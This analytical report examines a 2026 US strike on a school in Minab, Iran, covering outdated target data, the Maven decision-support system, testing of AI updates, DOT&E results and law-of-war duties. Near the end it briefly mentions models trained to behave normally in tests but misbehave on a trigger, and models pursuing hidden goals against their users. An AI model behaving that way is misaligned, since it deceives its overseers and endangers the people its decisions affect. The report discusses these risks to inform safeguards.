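The school had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and stood in the same walled compound. A fence went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had apparently identified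 the building as a school as early as seven years before the attack, but that the people who prepared the targets did not know this. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not cross-checked the target with the Israeli military.

Accounts differ on whether software contributed to the school strike in Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, notes that investigators were examining AI-assisted mapping tools as a possible cause, although officials thought this unlikely. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). O'Connor cites press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according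 to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The Pentagon could resolve much of this but had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In late June President Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States had carried out the strike.

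The public evidence shows only that the wrong label was in the DIA's data and dated from the years when the building belonged to the base, so it need not have come from an algorithm. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven passed the label into the strike plan, or whether it showed the officers how old the label was.

Several writers attribute Minab to speed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it. Defense One (2026) concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check the steps. Both may be right about the campaign as a whole. But the label had been wrong for about ten years and the attackers chose the day the war began, so the rush of the first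 24 hours cannot explain why nobody had corrected the list before then.

A letter published in July by Senator Kaine's office (2026) asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after the warning. According to the letter, the analyst's concerns were ignored, but the official who spoke to the Associated Press said they were not shared widely enough. The intelligence agencies need a better way to pass warnings on if this one never arrived, or a rule that somebody must answer warnings if it arrived and nobody acted.

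### Old labels and fast strikes

If 1 in 500 of the military buildings on a target list passes into civilian use each year, about 2 per cent of the entries will be wrong after ten years without checks, and a force that strikes 1,000 of them will hit about 20 civilian buildings. The error rate doesn't depend on the pace of the strikes, but at 50 a day the force hits about one civilian building a day and can stop after the first to recheck the rest of the list. At 1,000 a day, it hits all 20 before anybody confirms the first report. At Minab, the US military knew that it had struck the area but still needed time to verify that a school had been hit.

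Checking the list beforehand would take little work by comparison. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare an entry with a recent image and a public map, 13,000 entries would take 6,500 hours, roughly a year's work for three or four people. Some changes of use are invisible from above and would take longer to find, but this school had a painted sports field, brightly coloured walls and an online presence going back years.

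### Verification, validation and accreditation

Before armed forces rely on a model, they are supposed to validate it against the real world. Verification comes first and establishes that the program does what its designers intended, and an official's accreditation comes last. For the depot's delivery planner, the process might run as follows:

1. The depot states the intended use, such as planning one day's deliveries by truck and helicopter on open roads.
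2. It sets a standard in advance. The base might have to receive at least 90 per cent of the predicted tonnage on nine days out of ten.
3. Testers verify the program with cases whose answers they know, such as a day with no fuel.
4. They validate it by comparing its predictions with deliveries on past days that its builders did not use.
5. They record what they did not test, such as mined roads.
6. An official accredits that version for that use, or refuses.

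The depot's original model would pass the third step and still send eight trucks onto a mined road. A targeting system has a similar weakness, and testers who give it only correct labels will not learn how it handles outdated ones.

Frequent updates make testing harder because results apply only to the version tested. To be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure, because a program that failed exactly 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the company updates the program every two weeks and no results carry over, testers need about 300 new trials for each update. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 trials without a failure.

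When ordinary code changes, many earlier test results still hold. A programmer who changes only the fuel-stock screen can retest it and run a short standard check on the rest. A trained network is harder to divide up, because retraining it to recognise a new missile launcher changes numbers that it also uses to recognise buses. Language models add a further difficulty because an outside company usually trains them. One such model, Anthropic's Claude, is reportedly part of Maven. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memorandum that set a goal of putting new commercial models into service within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for 1,500 careful trials.

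Testers can save effort by running the old and new versions of a system on the same 10,000 past cases and examining only those where the answers differ. If there are 150 of these, a small team can review them in a week. The comparison reveals errors that the update introduced, but not errors that both versions share, such as those caused by an outdated label in the database.

### Matching the method to the problem

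Choosing a suitable kind of method can prevent some failures before testing starts. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues at RAND proposed a framework for this choice in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021). It describes command problems by features such as how fast the situation changes, how noisy the data are and how clear the goal is, and AI methods by capabilities such as speed, robustness and whether people can follow the reasoning. Experts judge which capabilities each kind of problem needs. The study found that real command problems differ greatly from the games in which researchers often demonstrate AI.

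Under this framework, an exact solver suits a single missile salvo, where the goal is clear and seconds count. Staff who maintain a list of buildings have months, but their data may be years old and an error can kill a hundred children, so they mostly need software that shows where each fact came from and when somebody last checked it. A single accreditation for all of Maven would therefore make little sense. The framework cannot replace testing, though, because it matches methods to problems using experts' opinions of what each method can do.

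### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Pentagon's independent test office is known by its director's title, Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains worse results than usual on two of its three main measures, which are whether a system is effective (able to carry out its mission), suitable (reliable, available and safe enough to use) and survivable (able to withstand attack, including cyberattack).

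| Judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 53% |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 30% |

With so few systems, some of this may be due to chance. If the long-run rate of effective systems were still 53 per cent, four or fewer out of 11 would be effective about one time in five. The systems also range from trucks to missiles, so the figures are weak evidence about planning software.

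DOT&E rejected only one test plan and one overall test strategy in the year, both because the programme lacked the resources to verify, validate and accredit its simulations. It reviewed 26 evaluations and judged the testing fully adequate in 16. Common faults included unvalidated models and tests of equipment that differed from what the forces received. DOT&E also found that many projects to modernise the department's networks and data services have no test strategy.

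The test workforce has shrunk recently, and DOT&E plans to study which skills are missing. It wants more people who understand software integration and data analysis, because measuring the performance and risk of AI systems requires both. It also wants to use data from manufacturers' tests and from systems in operation, and to build diagnostics into software, to help testers keep up with frequent updates. But manufacturers choose what they test, and busy headquarters staff record only the errors they notice. If Iran had not reported the strike on the school, it would have counted as a success in a log of missiles that hit their assigned coordinates.

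### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires scrutiny of weapons that find their own targets, but it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this a critical gap. They argue that such software shapes a decision before any person is involved, by determining which options the person sees.

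Other rules still apply when software gives advice. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and the law of war applies to every strike, whatever software the staff used to plan it. The most relevant provision, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats this duty as binding customary law.

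What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the duty with the use of data that were years out of date for a fixed site whose conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. A headquarters that sets its own pace has a weak excuse for not checking each target, even if it strikes 1,000 in a day. Software can make checking more or less feasible. If a program can compare 1,000 sites with recent images in an hour, a staff that skips the comparison has less excuse than a staff in 2003 would have had.

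The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that these legal duties belong to people. Its position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) accepts that software can improve human decisions but opposes using it to replace them. Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision resembles this position but does not ensure that they make the judgement Article 57 requires. An officer who approves a target because of a label that nobody has checked has made the final decision without making that judgement.

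### Who answers for an error

Many people shared the duty to verify the target at Minab. According to Just Security, they included Central Command's targeting officers, the military lawyers and the commander who approved the strike, and the DIA's role does not relieve them of that duty. A lawyer who reviewed the file would have read that the building was military, so the strike would probably have passed legal review.

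A war crime generally requires intent, and there is no public evidence that anybody in the chain knew the building was a school. Just Security considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty to update or check the data, knew or should have known about that duty, and neglected it. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it could not be brought against a civilian analyst or a software company. Investigators would also have to trace the missing check to a particular person, which is difficult when each office could reasonably assume that another had checked the data.

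The number of missiles also matters. Just Security reports three and describes pupils sheltering in a prayer room after the first. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school. If someone could have seen the result of the first missile before launching the next, they had a new duty to check. If all the missiles were already in flight when the first one hit, the only chance to check was before launch.

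### Do the remedies fit the failures?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mostly recommend ways to extend decision support safely, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on controlling its risks. A remedy deserves more weight if it addresses a documented failure.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Failure it addresses | Public evidence of that failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give software access to data that units hold separately | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | Knowledge stays in one office | The analyst's finding about the school |
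| Put data and evaluation teams in the commands | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | Too few people can test AI | DOT&E's staffing concerns |
| Name one accountable person for each engagement | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Everybody assumes that somebody else checked | Plausible at Minab, but unproven |
| Keep logs and readable reasoning | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Nobody can tell what the software contributed | The dispute over Minab |
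| Protect models from sabotage and hidden goals | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | A model works against its users | Laboratory experiments |
| Train operators and commanders in how AI fails | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Automation bias | The Patriot accidents of 2003 |

Better access to data is well suited to the problem at Minab, where one part of the intelligence system had information that another part needed. But it would also have shown the DIA's wrong label to more users. Each shared entry therefore needs a date, a source and a way for analysts to attach corrections that later users cannot miss.

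Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want commands to adopt new tools during real operations, so that engineers hear from users immediately. This works only if somebody checks the results. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

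Naming an accountable person gives that person a reason to check how old a label is, but no extra time to do it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want a careful human review at every stage of targeting. This would help most if each stage added new evidence, such as a satellite image from the current month.

Logs could show whether Maven presented the school as a target and what the officers saw when they approved it, and so whether the software or the procedure needs fixing. They would not have prevented the strike. Readable reasoning from a language model is less dependable evidence than logs, because the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways account for this by asking for reasoning that is faithful as well as readable.

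Of the safeguards, protection against sabotage has the least support from past cases. Researchers have trained models that behave normally in tests and misbehave when they meet a trigger, but no public case seems to involve a military planning system. Waiting for one would be unwise, since an enemy has an obvious motive to try and a successful attempt might stay hidden. Still, sabotage is a less certain danger than errors in target lists, so spending heavily to prevent it makes less sense while those lists go unchecked.

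Neither set of main recommendations includes updating the no-strike list, the Pentagon's record of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work on it stopped when Hegseth cut the office. The wider programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. It ended in 2025, and current and former officials believe it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

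Restoring the office would help only if it had enough staff to finish the list, which was out of date even before the cuts. Software could do much of the work, since comparing target coordinates with a map of schools is an ordinary database query. Lewis says such tools are lacking because armed forces rarely ask for them.
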